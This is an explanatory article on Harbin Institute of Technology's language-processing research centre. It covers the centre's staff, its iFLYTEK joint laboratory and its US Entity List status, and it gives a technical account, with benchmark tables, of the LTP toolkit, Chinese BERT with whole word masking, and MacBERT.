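# Natural language processing and large language models at Harbin Institute of Technology

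## The research centre, its partners and US export controls

Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) is a public university in Harbin, in north-east China, with further campuses in Weihai and Shenzhen. Its Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (HIT-SCIR) works on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Its best-known systems, which date from 2010 to 2024, are the Language Technology Platform (LTP), a toolkit for analysing Chinese sentences; Chinese BERT-wwm, a family of language models that the centre built with the company iFLYTEK; and HuoZi, a series of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and follow written instructions.

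HIT-SCIR dates back to about 2000. The list of doctoral graduates on Harbin Institute of Technology's site for the centre opens with a single student from the 2000 intake, Qin Bing, and the site's copyright line starts at 2001. Qin now directs the centre, according to the university's staff list. Liu Ting, who has supervised many of the centre's doctoral students, is a vice president of the university. Che Wanxiang, from the 2004 intake, is the centre's vice director, according to the university's member pages. Che also co-chaired the programme committee of ACL 2025, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and one of the field's main conferences.

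The centre has kept many of its graduates. Zhao Yanyan, Zhang Weinan and Ding Xiao all earned doctorates there and now hold posts at HIT, where Zhang is executive dean of the School of Artificial Intelligence. Others had gone to Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and iFLYTEK by 2014, according to a list the centre drew up that year.

The centre has two names, so it can look like two organisations. Its website now uses Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics, while the staff list and many members' pages keep the older "Information Retrieval". Harbin Institute of Technology's *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021) uses both, with the newer name as the title and the older one in the first sentence. According to that page, the centre had seven permanent staff, four of them professors, and had recently produced about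 500 papers. The seven exclude doctoral and master's students, who make up most of the people on the centre's member pages.

Staff and students are divided into groups by subject. In January 2026 the website listed nine: language analysis, dialogue, text generation, affective computing (the study of emotion and opinion in text), question answering, knowledge mining, health, decision-making and brain-inspired computing. By July it listed eight, as decision-making and brain-inspired computing had been combined, and knowledge mining had been renamed "knowledge computing". Two other new names reflect changes in the field. The language analysis group had become "language agents" (an agent is a language model that carries out tasks with some independence), and the text generation group had become "trustworthy generation".

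HIT has a second, older line of language research, which outsiders sometimes confuse with the first. Li Sheng began work on Chinese–English machine translation there in 1985, and his group is now part of the Research Center on Language Technology, which Yang Muyun directs. This centre is separate and had 13 teachers of its own, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's *语言技术研究中心* (2020). Its achievements include an early system, finished in 1990, for entering whole Chinese sentences by typing them in Roman letters.

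### iFLYTEK and the joint laboratory

HIT-SCIR's most important industrial partner is iFLYTEK, a Chinese technology company that became known for speech recognition. The centre and the company's research arm, iFLYTEK Research, founded the Joint Laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK Research (HFL). HFL describes itself as the core research and development team of the company's "iFLYTEK Super Brain" project on its page at Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and data. HFL works on large language models, pre-trained language models and machine reading comprehension, in which a program answers questions about a given passage.

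The same page lists 134 models and ten datasets. Many of the models are adapted from other developers' work, such as Chinese versions of Llama, the model family of the American company Meta. One of the datasets is CMRC 2018, a Chinese reading comprehension test. In January 2026 the centre announced that HFL had won the 2025 best paper award of the IEEE Signal Processing Society, an international engineering body.

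### The US Entity List

The US Commerce Department has put both founders of HFL on its Entity List, in separate decisions and for unrelated reasons. The list names foreign organisations that may receive items subject to the Export Administration Regulations only with a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these regulations. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

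iFLYTEK's listing came first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 9 October 2019 and covered 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in the Xinjiang region, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them iFLYTEK and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The committee found that the 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It made this finding about the group as a whole, and the notice contains no account of what iFLYTEK in particular had supplied or to whom.

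Under the 2019 terms, anyone sending iFLYTEK an item covered by US export rules needs a licence. Officials judge applications case by case for eight narrow classes of goods, software and technology, and for certain consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. They review all other applications under a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal.

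The Commerce Department announced on 22 May 2020 that it would also add HIT to the Entity List, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The listing took effect on 5 June with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). The committee said that HIT and two Harbin technology companies had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support programmes for the People's Liberation Army, and that HIT specifically had "sought to use U.S. technology for Chinese missile programs". The notice gives no example of such a purchase, so outside readers cannot use it to check the finding. It does not mention language technology or HIT-SCIR.

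HIT's terms were slightly stricter than iFLYTEK's. Exporters needed a licence to send HIT any item covered by the export rules, and applications faced a presumption of denial, with no classes of items set aside for case-by-case review. Neither listing allowed licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some goods without applying for a licence. HIT's entry gives addresses in Harbin, Weihai and Shenzhen.

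### What a listing restricts

An exporter needs the licence for any transaction in which the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user, whether the goods are shipped from the United States or are already in China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), an American company may still buy from a listed organisation, or do other business with it in which no controlled item changes hands, though the Bureau advises caution in both cases.

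A university's listing covers its internal divisions because they are legally part of the university. HIT-SCIR therefore falls under HIT's entry, although the entry does not name it. HFL's status is less clear, but both of its parents are listed, so a controlled shipment to either of them for the laboratory's use would need a licence. The Bureau does not automatically extend a listing to legally distinct affiliates, such as a separately incorporated company.

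That last point may change. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule that would also apply the controls to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50% or more. It suspended the rule for one year that November (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025) and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

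Professors and other employees of a listed university come under the same licence terms as the university, but its students do not. An American company may need a licence to show a visiting HIT professor controlled source code, even inside the United States, because the rules treat the disclosure as an export. The Bureau regards a student's enrolment at a listed university as a warning sign that calls for extra checks, and the ordinary rules on disclosing technology to foreign nationals still apply to students.

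The export rules do not cover information that results from fundamental research, so an American company may work with a listed university on a project whose results both sides are free to publish. The exemption does not apply if either side restricts publication of the results or methods, and the data that goes into a project may be controlled even when the findings are not.

Published software gets similar treatment. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the US federal code (eCFR), unclassified software or technology counts as published, and so is not subject to the export rules, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript to a journal or conference with the intention that it will become public if accepted. The exceptions are some encryption software and files for making firearms. The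 Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, relies on this section in its guidance on open-source software and export controls.

For a group like HIT-SCIR, the controls roughly separate what it has to buy from what anyone can download. An American supplier would need a licence to ship it a server with US-made processors, but the group could read American papers and use openly published American code without one. Software that is free of charge but restricts redistribution is a less certain case, because the definition of published software depends on the absence of such restrictions. The Bureau has no authority over imports into the United States, so the listing does not stop Americans from downloading the centre's own tools.

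### The response in China

The first effect that newspapers reported involved MATLAB, a commercial technical computing program widely used by science and engineering students. Its American developer, MathWorks, told users at HIT and at Harbin Engineering University, which the Bureau had listed on the same day, that new US regulations prohibited it from giving them technical or customer support. Lew and Xue reported in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that students had lost access to the program and that some pointed to open-source technology as an alternative.

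An HIT spokesman said that the university had learned of the ban the previous weekend, was investigating its impact and did not yet know how many students and subjects it would affect, according to CCAS India's *CHINA-US*, which summarises a newspaper report of 12 June 2020. That weekend was 6–7 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's announcement, so the spokesman may have meant the loss of MATLAB rather than the listing itself.

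On 12 June, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying responded to a question about the MATLAB ban by saying that no sanction could stop the pace of China's technological development, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020).

### Some basic terms

A **token** is the unit of text that a language model processes. In Chinese it is often a single character, so 哈尔滨 (Harbin) makes three tokens. In English it is usually a word or part of one, and "segmentation" might become "segment" and "ation".

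**Word segmentation** means deciding where words begin and end in Chinese text, which is written without spaces. In a well-known example, 南京市长江大桥 means "Nanjing City Yangtze River Bridge" when divided as 南京市 / 长江大桥, but "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao", a nonexistent person, when divided as 南京 / 市长 / 江大桥.

**Pre-training** is training a model on a large body of unlabelled text before giving it any particular task. For example, the model might have to fill in the missing word "Harbin" in "The Songhua River flows through ____". The original text contains the answer, so nobody needs to label examples by hand, and the training text can run to billions of words.

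**Fine-tuning** is further training of a pre-trained model on examples of a task or of desired answers. For instance, a developer might build a program that sorts hotel reviews by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand reviews that people have marked as favourable or unfavourable.

**F1** is a score from 0 to 100 that combines two measures. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. The formula is

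F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

with the result multiplied by 100. Suppose the correct segmentation of the bridge's name is 南京市 / 长江大桥 and a system produces 南京市 / 长江 / 大桥. One of its three words is right, for a precision of 1/3, and it has found one of the two correct words, for a recall of 1/2. Its F1 is 40. A simple average of the two measures would give about 42, because F1 always leans towards the lower one.

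## The Language Technology Platform for analysing Chinese sentences

HIT-SCIR built LTP so other researchers would not have to write their own programs for marking the words, grammar and meaning of Chinese text. *LTP* (Che, Li and Liu, 2010) described writing such programs as slow and laborious, especially for Chinese, which had fewer existing tools.

The 2010 version of LTP was written in C++ and had six modules, each with its own statistical model. They divided text into words, labelled each word's part of speech, found names, chose between the senses of ambiguous words, worked out the grammatical links between words, and identified who did what to whom. The word segmenter had an F1 of 97.4 and processed 185 kilobytes of text a second. The grammatical parser was much slower, at 0.2 kilobytes (about 100 Chinese characters) a second, and gave only 73.91% of words both the right link and the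 right label. Even so, in a 2009 international competition covering several languages, the centre's parser had come third and the centre's combined system for grammar and meaning had come first. Much of the training text came from one newspaper, the *People's Daily*, so the scores are a poor guide to how LTP would have handled informal writing.

The modules ran in sequence, so a mistake in an early one could cause errors in all the later ones. For example, if the segmenter joined a person's name to the verb that followed, the later modules could not recognise the name as a separate word.

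Users could install LTP only on Windows, but they could send it text from other systems through a web service. By 2010, more than 350 research institutes had obtained free academic licences, and the technology companies Huawei and Kingsoft had bought commercial ones.

### One sentence through six tasks

The neural version, N-LTP, replaced the separate models with one network that has six outputs. In *N-LTP*, Che, Feng and colleagues (2021) dropped the module for word senses and added semantic dependency parsing. They demonstrated the system on the sentence 他叫汤姆去拿外衣, "He told Tom to get his coat" (literally "he tell Tom go fetch coat"). The first four characters alone would mean "He is called Tom", so the right analysis of 叫 depends on the rest of the sentence.

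N-LTP uses an encoder, a large network that turns each character into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector reflects both the character and the rest of the sentence, so 叫 gets different vectors in the Chinese for "He is called Tom" and "He told Tom to get his coat". Six much smaller networks, called decoders, use these vectors to carry out the six tasks.

For **word segmentation**, the decoder calculates the probability of labels such as "begins a word" and "continues a word" for each character. In 他叫汤姆去拿外衣, 姆 continues the word that 汤 begins, and 衣 continues the word that 外 begins. The other four characters are words on their own, which gives 他 / 叫 / 汤姆 / 去 / 拿 / 外衣.

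**Part-of-speech tagging** labels these six words as pronoun, verb, proper noun, verb, verb and noun. The decoder uses only the vector of each word's first character. It can classify 外衣 ("coat") from the vector of 外 ("outer") because the encoder has made that vector reflect the second character too.

**Named entity recognition** finds where each name starts and ends and labels its type. In this sentence, it labels 汤姆 as a person. An extra layer in the decoder accounts for the distance and direction between parts of the sentence.

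**Dependency parsing** links each word to one other word, its head, so that the links form a tree. The main verb 叫 ("tell") is the root. 他 ("he") depends on it as its subject, and 外衣 depends on 拿 ("fetch") as its object. The decoder scores every possible pairing of head and dependent. Six words make 30 pairings, not counting the choice of root. The Eisner algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

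**Semantic dependency parsing** links words by meaning and allows a word more than one head. In "He told Tom to fetch the coat", Tom is both the person told and the person who will fetch the coat. A semantic graph can show both links, while a dependency tree can show only one. The decoder scores each pair of words separately and links those with a probability above 0.5.

**Semantic role labelling** identifies who did what to whom for each verb. For 叫, "he" is the teller, "Tom" is the person told, and "go fetch coat" is the instruction. For 拿, "Tom" is the fetcher and "coat" is the thing fetched. This decoder also scores pairs of words, but then uses a conditional random field, which compares whole sequences of labels instead of choosing each label separately.

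### Training one model from six teachers

The encoder is a Chinese version of ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model. During pre-training, a small network replaces some tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the main network learns to detect the replacements. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on all six tasks at once, so that what it learned from one task could help with another.

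Training a model on several tasks at once can also hurt its performance, because a change that helps one task may hurt another. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2019) noted in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* that models trained this way often did worse than models trained on a single task. N-LTP adopts their remedy, a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. The developers first train a separate "teacher" for each task, then train a single "student" on all the tasks, using both the teachers' predictions and the correct answers.

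A teacher's prediction contains more information than a bare answer, because it gives a probability for every possible label. But a student that only imitates its teachers will learn their mistakes too. Clark and colleagues therefore introduced teacher annealing, which gradually shifts the student's target from the teacher's prediction to the correct label:

target = λ × correct label + (1 − λ) × teacher's prediction

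The weight λ rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end.

Suppose the student is learning the part of speech of 叫 in the sentence about Tom. The right answer is "verb", but 叫 can also be a preposition meaning roughly "by", and the teacher wrongly prefers that reading. It gives "verb" a probability of 0.4 and "preposition" 0.6. A quarter of the way through training, the target for "verb" is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. The whole course looks like this:

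| λ | Target for "verb" | Target for "preposition" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The student starts out copying the teacher's error, but the target favours the right answer once λ passes one sixth.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Separate models averaged 84.0, ordinary joint training 85.5, and joint training with distillation and annealing 86.0. Distillation without annealing, with λ kept at 0 so that the student only imitated its teachers, averaged 85.5, the same as ordinary joint training.

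The six tasks have training sets of different sizes, and the largest could dominate training. N-LTP therefore draws examples from each task with a probability proportional to the size of its dataset raised to the power 0.75. If one dataset is ten times as large as another, N-LTP draws from it about 5.6 times (10^0.75) as often. With only those two datasets, the smaller would supply about 15% of the examples, compared with 9% if sampling were proportional to size.

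### The comparison with Stanza

Che and colleagues compared N-LTP with Stanza, a toolkit from Stanford University that handles many languages, including Chinese. Stanza covered four of the six tasks. The scores are F1:

| Task | Stanza | N-LTP, six separate models | N-LTP, one joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | 92.40 | 98.55 | 99.18 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 98.10 | 98.35 | 98.69 |
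| Named entities | 89.50 | 95.41 | 95.97 |
| Dependency parsing | 84.98 | 90.12 | 90.19 |
| Semantic dependency parsing | – | 74.47 | 76.62 |
| Semantic role labelling | – | 79.23 | 79.49 |

N-LTP scored higher than Stanza on all four tasks they share, but joint training accounts for little of its lead. In segmentation, the separately trained models were already 6.15 points ahead, and joint training added 0.63. In dependency parsing it added 0.07, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Only semantic dependency parsing gained more than a point from joint training. The table doesn't include a joint model trained without distillation, so it doesn't show how much of these gains came from the teacher models.

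Most of the lead more likely comes from the pre-trained encoder. Stanza did not use one, as Feng (2021) pointed out in *【NLP】N-LTP*. Feng, a co-author of the N-LTP paper, also wrote that the main comparison used LTP's own data, whereas the paper says it used the datasets Stanza had adopted. If Feng's description fits the published table, Stanza may have been at a disadvantage, because Chinese datasets differ in how they divide text into words.

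The advantage of a single model is clearer in speed and memory. Che and colleagues ran each system on 10,000 sentences from the *People's Daily*, using one Nvidia V100 graphics processor:

| System | Tasks | Sentences per second | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 4 | 56.16 | 1,227.70 |
| N-LTP, separate models | 6 | 93.98 | 2,471.60 |
| N-LTP, joint model | 6 | 242.03 | 651.00 |

The joint model was 4.3 times as fast as Stanza and used about half the memory, while doing two more tasks. (The paper's text gives 4.3 as the speedup over separately trained models, but its measurements put that speedup at 2.6.) The saving comes from sharing the encoder, by far the largest part of the system. The joint model runs one encoder per sentence instead of the six that separate models need.

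### A failure on semantic dependencies

Che and colleagues also compared N-LTP with the best published system for each task, on seven public datasets. For this test they replaced ELECTRA with BERT, an earlier pre-trained model that the other systems had used. Joint training had the best score on six of the seven datasets. Compared with separate training, it helped most with semantic role labelling (81.65 against 78.20) and dependency parsing (84.03 against 81.69).

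The exception was CCL2020, a set of Chinese sentences annotated with semantic dependencies. The joint model scored 75.76, below both the separately trained model (76.27) and the best rival, SuPar (80.38). Che and colleagues attributed this to the many task-specific tricks in SuPar, whereas N-LTP used only its basic framework.

That may explain why SuPar won, but not why joint training did worse than separate training with the same basic design. The half-point loss is small and could be chance, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the tasks help each other, because semantic dependency parsing had gained the most from joint training in the comparison with Stanza. The encoder and the data both differed between the two tests, so either could have caused the reversal.

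### Licence, upkeep and present use

N-LTP's licence is more restrictive than the paper's description, "fully open-sourced", usually implies. According to HIT-SCIR's *LTP 4*, the project's main documentation, the source code is free for universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and individual researchers unless they use it commercially. Companies and other institutions must always pay. Anyone can download the code and the models, so compliance depends largely on users' honesty.

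Development has slowed. The latest release, 4.2.14, dates from 8 June 2024, according to Safety CLI's *Ltp*, a page that tracks the package's security. The code was still changing in March 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 5,063 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub. DepScope's *ltp*, an undated page from another package tracker, lists about 1,000 downloads a week, a figure that leaves out people using existing copies and may include automated downloads. The Python package for the older C++ version now gets very little maintenance, and HIT-SCIR's *pyltp* page directs users to LTP 4.

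Large language models can do all six tasks when prompted in ordinary language, and many programs no longer need the tasks as a separate step. For example, a model can answer questions about a contract without a parse tree. Explicit analysis is still useful when a program has to process a lot of text with little computing power or needs results in a fixed format.

LTP 4 includes a model that uses the perceptron, a simple learning method that long predates modern neural networks. The model handles only segmentation, parts of speech and named entities, but HIT-SCIR gives its speed as 21,581 sentences a second on 16 processor threads. The same documentation lists the standard neural model at 39 sentences a second, without specifying the hardware. At those rates, 100 million sentences would take the perceptron about 77 minutes and the neural model about 30 days. The perceptron is only slightly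 less accurate. It scores 97.93 on segmentation, against 98.7 for the standard neural model, and it scores higher than the smallest neural model on all three tasks.

A Chinese text search program may have to divide documents and queries into words in the same way for them to match. LTP's segmenter labels every character and cannot add or reword anything, as a language model sometimes does when it copies out a passage. Users can also add their own words, such as product names, to its dictionary, or train a model on private data. Companies have also offered this kind of analysis as a service. Alibaba Cloud's *依存句法分析(通用-CTB标签)*, an undated guide for developers, describes a dependency parser that takes up to 120 characters at a time and returns each word with its head and a label.

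LTP can also prepare text for training language models. HIT-SCIR and iFLYTEK used it to mark word boundaries in the training text for Chinese BERT-wwm.

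## Chinese BERT with whole word masking

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Like the encoder in N-LTP, it turns each token into a vector that reflects the rest of the passage. In Google's Chinese version, each Chinese character is a token. HIT-SCIR and iFLYTEK trained that version further on a harder task, whole word masking, and released the result in June 2019 as Chinese BERT-wwm.

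### Hiding characters and hiding words

Google pre-trained BERT mainly by masked language modelling. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 10% as they are. The model then has to predict the original token at every chosen position. For each one, the program calculates a loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

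Training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller.

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, illustrated their change with a sentence meaning "use a language model to predict the probability of the next word". In Chinese it is 使用语言模型来预测下一个词的概率. Ordinary masking might hide one character of 模型 ("model") and one of 预测 ("predict"):

使用语言□型来□测下一个词的概率

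Whole word masking hides both characters of each word:

使用语言□□来□□下一个词的概率

In the ordinary version, the visible 型 makes 模 much easier to guess. After 语言 ("language"), the most likely words ending in 型 are 模型 and 类型 ("type"), so a model can do well just by learning which characters tend to occur together. When both characters are hidden, 知识 ("knowledge") and 规则 ("rules") would also fit, and the best remaining clue is the phrase about the probability of the next word. If the model gives 模 a probability of 0.9 when 型 is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, the loss (using natural logarithms) rises from 0.11 to 1.61, so the model has much more to learn from the harder version.

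The example hides four characters instead of two, but Cui and colleagues kept Google's overall masking percentage, so whole word masking makes fewer but longer gaps in a passage.

Whole word masking came from Google, which had already applied it to English. BERT splits a long English word such as "probability" into pieces, and spaces in the original text show which pieces belong together. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Cui and colleagues used LTP's word segmenter to find the boundaries. Only pre-training needs LTP. The finished model still takes individual characters as input, and users could substitute it for Google's Chinese BERT without changing the vocabulary or settings.

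Any error in LTP's segmentation becomes an error in the masking. For example, LTP might split the legal term 不当得利 ("unjust enrichment") into two words, 不当 and 得利. The training program could then hide one half and leave the other as a clue, which is the problem whole word masking is supposed to remove.

Cui and colleagues raised this possibility to help explain a weak result on CJRC, a reading comprehension test based on Chinese court judgments, where BERT-wwm's average F1 was 74.4 and BERT's was 74.3. They did not test the explanation. The effect would have to be indirect, because LTP had segmented Wikipedia articles, not the judgments. Segmentation errors would matter more to a developer who continued pre-training on legal documents, as the 2019 report recommends for text very different from Wikipedia.

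### Training and variants

Cui and colleagues described whole word masking as a "patch" for BERT and did not train a new model from scratch. They started from Google's Chinese BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and used 13.6 million lines of Chinese Wikipedia in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Training had two stages:

| Stage | Steps | Maximum length in tokens | Passages per step |
|---|---|---|---|
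| 1 | 100,000 | 128 | 2,560 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 512 | 384 |

Short passages take less computation to process, and longer ones train the model to connect distant parts of a text. Together the two stages covered up to 52 billion tokens. Chinese Wikipedia had about 0.4 billion words, so the model was trained on the same articles dozens of times.

The training ran on Cloud TPUs, machine-learning processors that Google designs and rents out over the internet. The 2019 report acknowledges support from Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, and first appeared before the US government put either partner on the Entity List. Two later papers, from 2020 and 2021, also acknowledge TPU access through the programme but do not give dates for the work that used it.

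BERT-wwm was the first of a series. Models with "ext" (for "extended") in their names were trained on other encyclopedias, news and question-and-answer websites as well as Wikipedia. The RoBERTa-wwm models also used parts of RoBERTa, Facebook's revision of the BERT training method. Unlike BERT, they were not trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, and their training used passages of up to 512 tokens throughout.

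| Model | Training text (words) | Layers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 0.4 billion | 12 | Google's Chinese BERT |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 5.4 billion | 12 | Google's Chinese BERT |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 5.4 billion | 12 | Google's Chinese BERT |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 5.4 billion | 24 | From scratch |

The large model has 324 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about three times as many as the 12-layer RoBERTa model. In the 2021 journal version of the paper, Cui and colleagues added smaller models for users with less computing power. The smallest, with three layers and 38 million parameters, scored 2.8 points lower in accuracy than the 12-layer RoBERTa model on a review-sorting task, but 7.6 F1 points lower on reading comprehension.

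Companies can use these models more freely than LTP. HFL's *chinese-roberta-wwm-ext-large* page on Hugging Face lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use without payment.

### Scores on Chinese tasks

Fine-tuning the same model twice can give different scores because the order of the examples and some of the starting values are random. Cui and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model ten times on each task and reported both the average and the best score.

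Their main reading comprehension test was CMRC 2018, in which the model has to pick out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree completely with the reference answer, while F1 gives credit for partial overlap. The test also has a "challenge set" of questions that need a deeper understanding of the passage. The ten-run averages were:

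| Model | Test set, exact match | Challenge set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.7 | 41.3 |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | 68.2 | 42.8 |
| BERT-wwm | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 70.0 | 44.6 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 71.4 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 72.4 | 57.5 |

The best of the ten runs were higher:

| Model | Test set, exact match | Challenge set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | 69.4 | 44.3 |
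| BERT-wwm | 70.5 | 47.0 |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 71.4 | 47.3 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 74.2 | 60.1 |

On the challenge set, BERT-wwm scored 2.6 points higher than BERT on average and 3.7 points higher in their best runs. The average is more reliable because one lucky run can determine the best score. BERT-wwm's best run was 3.1 points above its average, which is more than its average lead over BERT. Still, its average was higher than BERT's best run, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

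The challenge set was also unusual. On the ordinary test sets of all eight tasks in the 2019 report, BERT-wwm's average F1 or accuracy was 0 to 0.5 points higher than BERT's.

Cui and colleagues also compared their models with ERNIE, from the Chinese internet company Baidu. Baidu had earlier used a similar method, hiding whole names and phrases, and had trained ERNIE on about seven times as many sentences as BERT-wwm, including posts from web forums. ERNIE did better than BERT-wwm on three of the eight tasks. In XNLI, which involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, ERNIE averaged 78.2% on the test set and BERT-wwm 78.0%. ERNIE also scored higher in sorting reviews (95.3% against 95.0%) and in recognising questions with the same meaning (87.0% against 86.8%).

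These margins are small, but the 2019 report suggests that training on web text helped ERNIE with informal writing. ERNIE did much worse on DRCD, a reading comprehension test in Traditional Chinese, with an average F1 of 82.3 against BERT-wwm's 89.0. Cui and colleagues could not find some common Traditional characters in ERNIE's vocabulary. They had also converted ERNIE from Baidu's software to Google's, and warned that their scores might not show its true performance.

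### How much did the masking contribute?

Besides its different masking, BERT-wwm had 200,000 more training steps than Google's BERT and used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. A fair test of the masking would need a version of Google's model with the same extra training but ordinary masking. The 2019 report includes no such model, so its scores cannot show how much of the 2.6-point gain came from hiding whole words.

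Most of the later improvement came from changes other than whole word masking. Between BERT and RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, average F1 on the challenge set rose by 16.2 points. Whole word masking and the extra training steps together account for 2.6 of these. Adding more text brought 0.7, the change to RoBERTa's training method 4.5, and the larger model 8.4. The length of training also varied, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of each change. The journal version, for instance, lists two million steps for BERT-wwm, ten times the number in the 2019 report, though this figure may be for the "ext" model.

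Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University, later ran a more direct test in *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* They trained three models from scratch for the same number of steps on the same 80 billion characters of news, encyclopedia articles and novels. One model used character masking, one used whole word masking and one used both. The word boundaries came from Tencent's own segmenter, not LTP.

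Dai and colleagues then had the models correct sentences by learners of Chinese, without any fine-tuning. In one sentence, the learner had written 破害 instead of 破坏 ("destroy"), and the model had to replace 害. In another, about the generation gap, the learner had used 深刻 ("profound") where 严重 ("serious") was needed, so the model had to replace both characters. Other sentences had characters missing. The scores are the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice was right:

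| Correction | Character masking | Whole word masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one character | 77.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Insert two | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Insert three or more | 13.3 | 19.3 | 20.6 |
| Replace one character | 67.4 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| Replace two | 20.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Replace three or more | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.4 |

Character masking was clearly best for single characters. Correcting 破害 depends on learning that 坏 often follows 破, and whole word masking provides little training in this because it usually hides both characters together. For two characters, whole word masking beat character masking by five or six points. The model trained with both methods came first or a close second in every row except the two for single characters, where it was still well ahead of whole word masking alone.

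This combined model has the highest overall averages in Dai and colleagues' results, but those averages weight the three lengths equally, even though more than 70% of the corrections involved only one character. If every correction counted equally, character masking would lead by about 65 to 62 on insertions and 53 to 49 on replacements.

These exercises resemble pre-training, but most users care more about performance after fine-tuning. On six such tasks, including classifying news and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the models trained from scratch averaged 68.7 with character masking, 70.8 with whole word masking and 70.7 with both. Much of the gap came from one keyword task on which the character masking model did badly.

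Dai and colleagues also gave Google's Chinese BERT further training with each method, which is close to the comparison missing from the 2019 report. Character masking averaged 71.0, whole word masking 71.3 and both together 71.2, while the original BERT scored 71.4. The choice of masking therefore made little difference on these tasks when training began from an existing model. The experiment did not include reading comprehension, where BERT-wwm had gained most, so whole word masking may still have helped there.

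Developers still use whole word masking. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The model's developers hid 30% of the text at the start of training and gradually reduced the share to 15%.

### MacBERT: similar words in place of the mask

Whole word masking did not fix another weakness of BERT. The model is pre-trained on text containing a mask symbol that never appears in the text people give the finished model. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2020) removed the symbol altogether. Their model, MacBERT, is trained to correct wrong words instead of filling gaps ("Mac" is short for "masked language modelling as correction").

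The training program still selects 15% of the words, in runs of one to four. It replaces 80% of these with words of similar meaning and 10% with random words, and leaves 10% unchanged. The example sentence might become 使用语法建模来预见下一个词的几率, roughly "use grammar modelling to foresee the chance of the next word", and the model has to restore the original words. MacBERT also learns to predict whether two consecutive passages are in the right order.

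Cui and colleagues compared MacBERT with the RoBERTa-wwm-ext models. These are ten-run averages on the test sets, except in the row for the challenge set:

| Task | RoBERTa, 12 layers | MacBERT, 12 layers | RoBERTa, 24 layers | MacBERT, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRC 2018, F1 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| CMRC 2018 challenge set, F1 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| DRCD, F1 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
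| CJRC, F1 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| XNLI, accuracy | 78.3 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 |

MacBERT helped the smaller model on every task in the table. The larger one improved noticeably only on DRCD.

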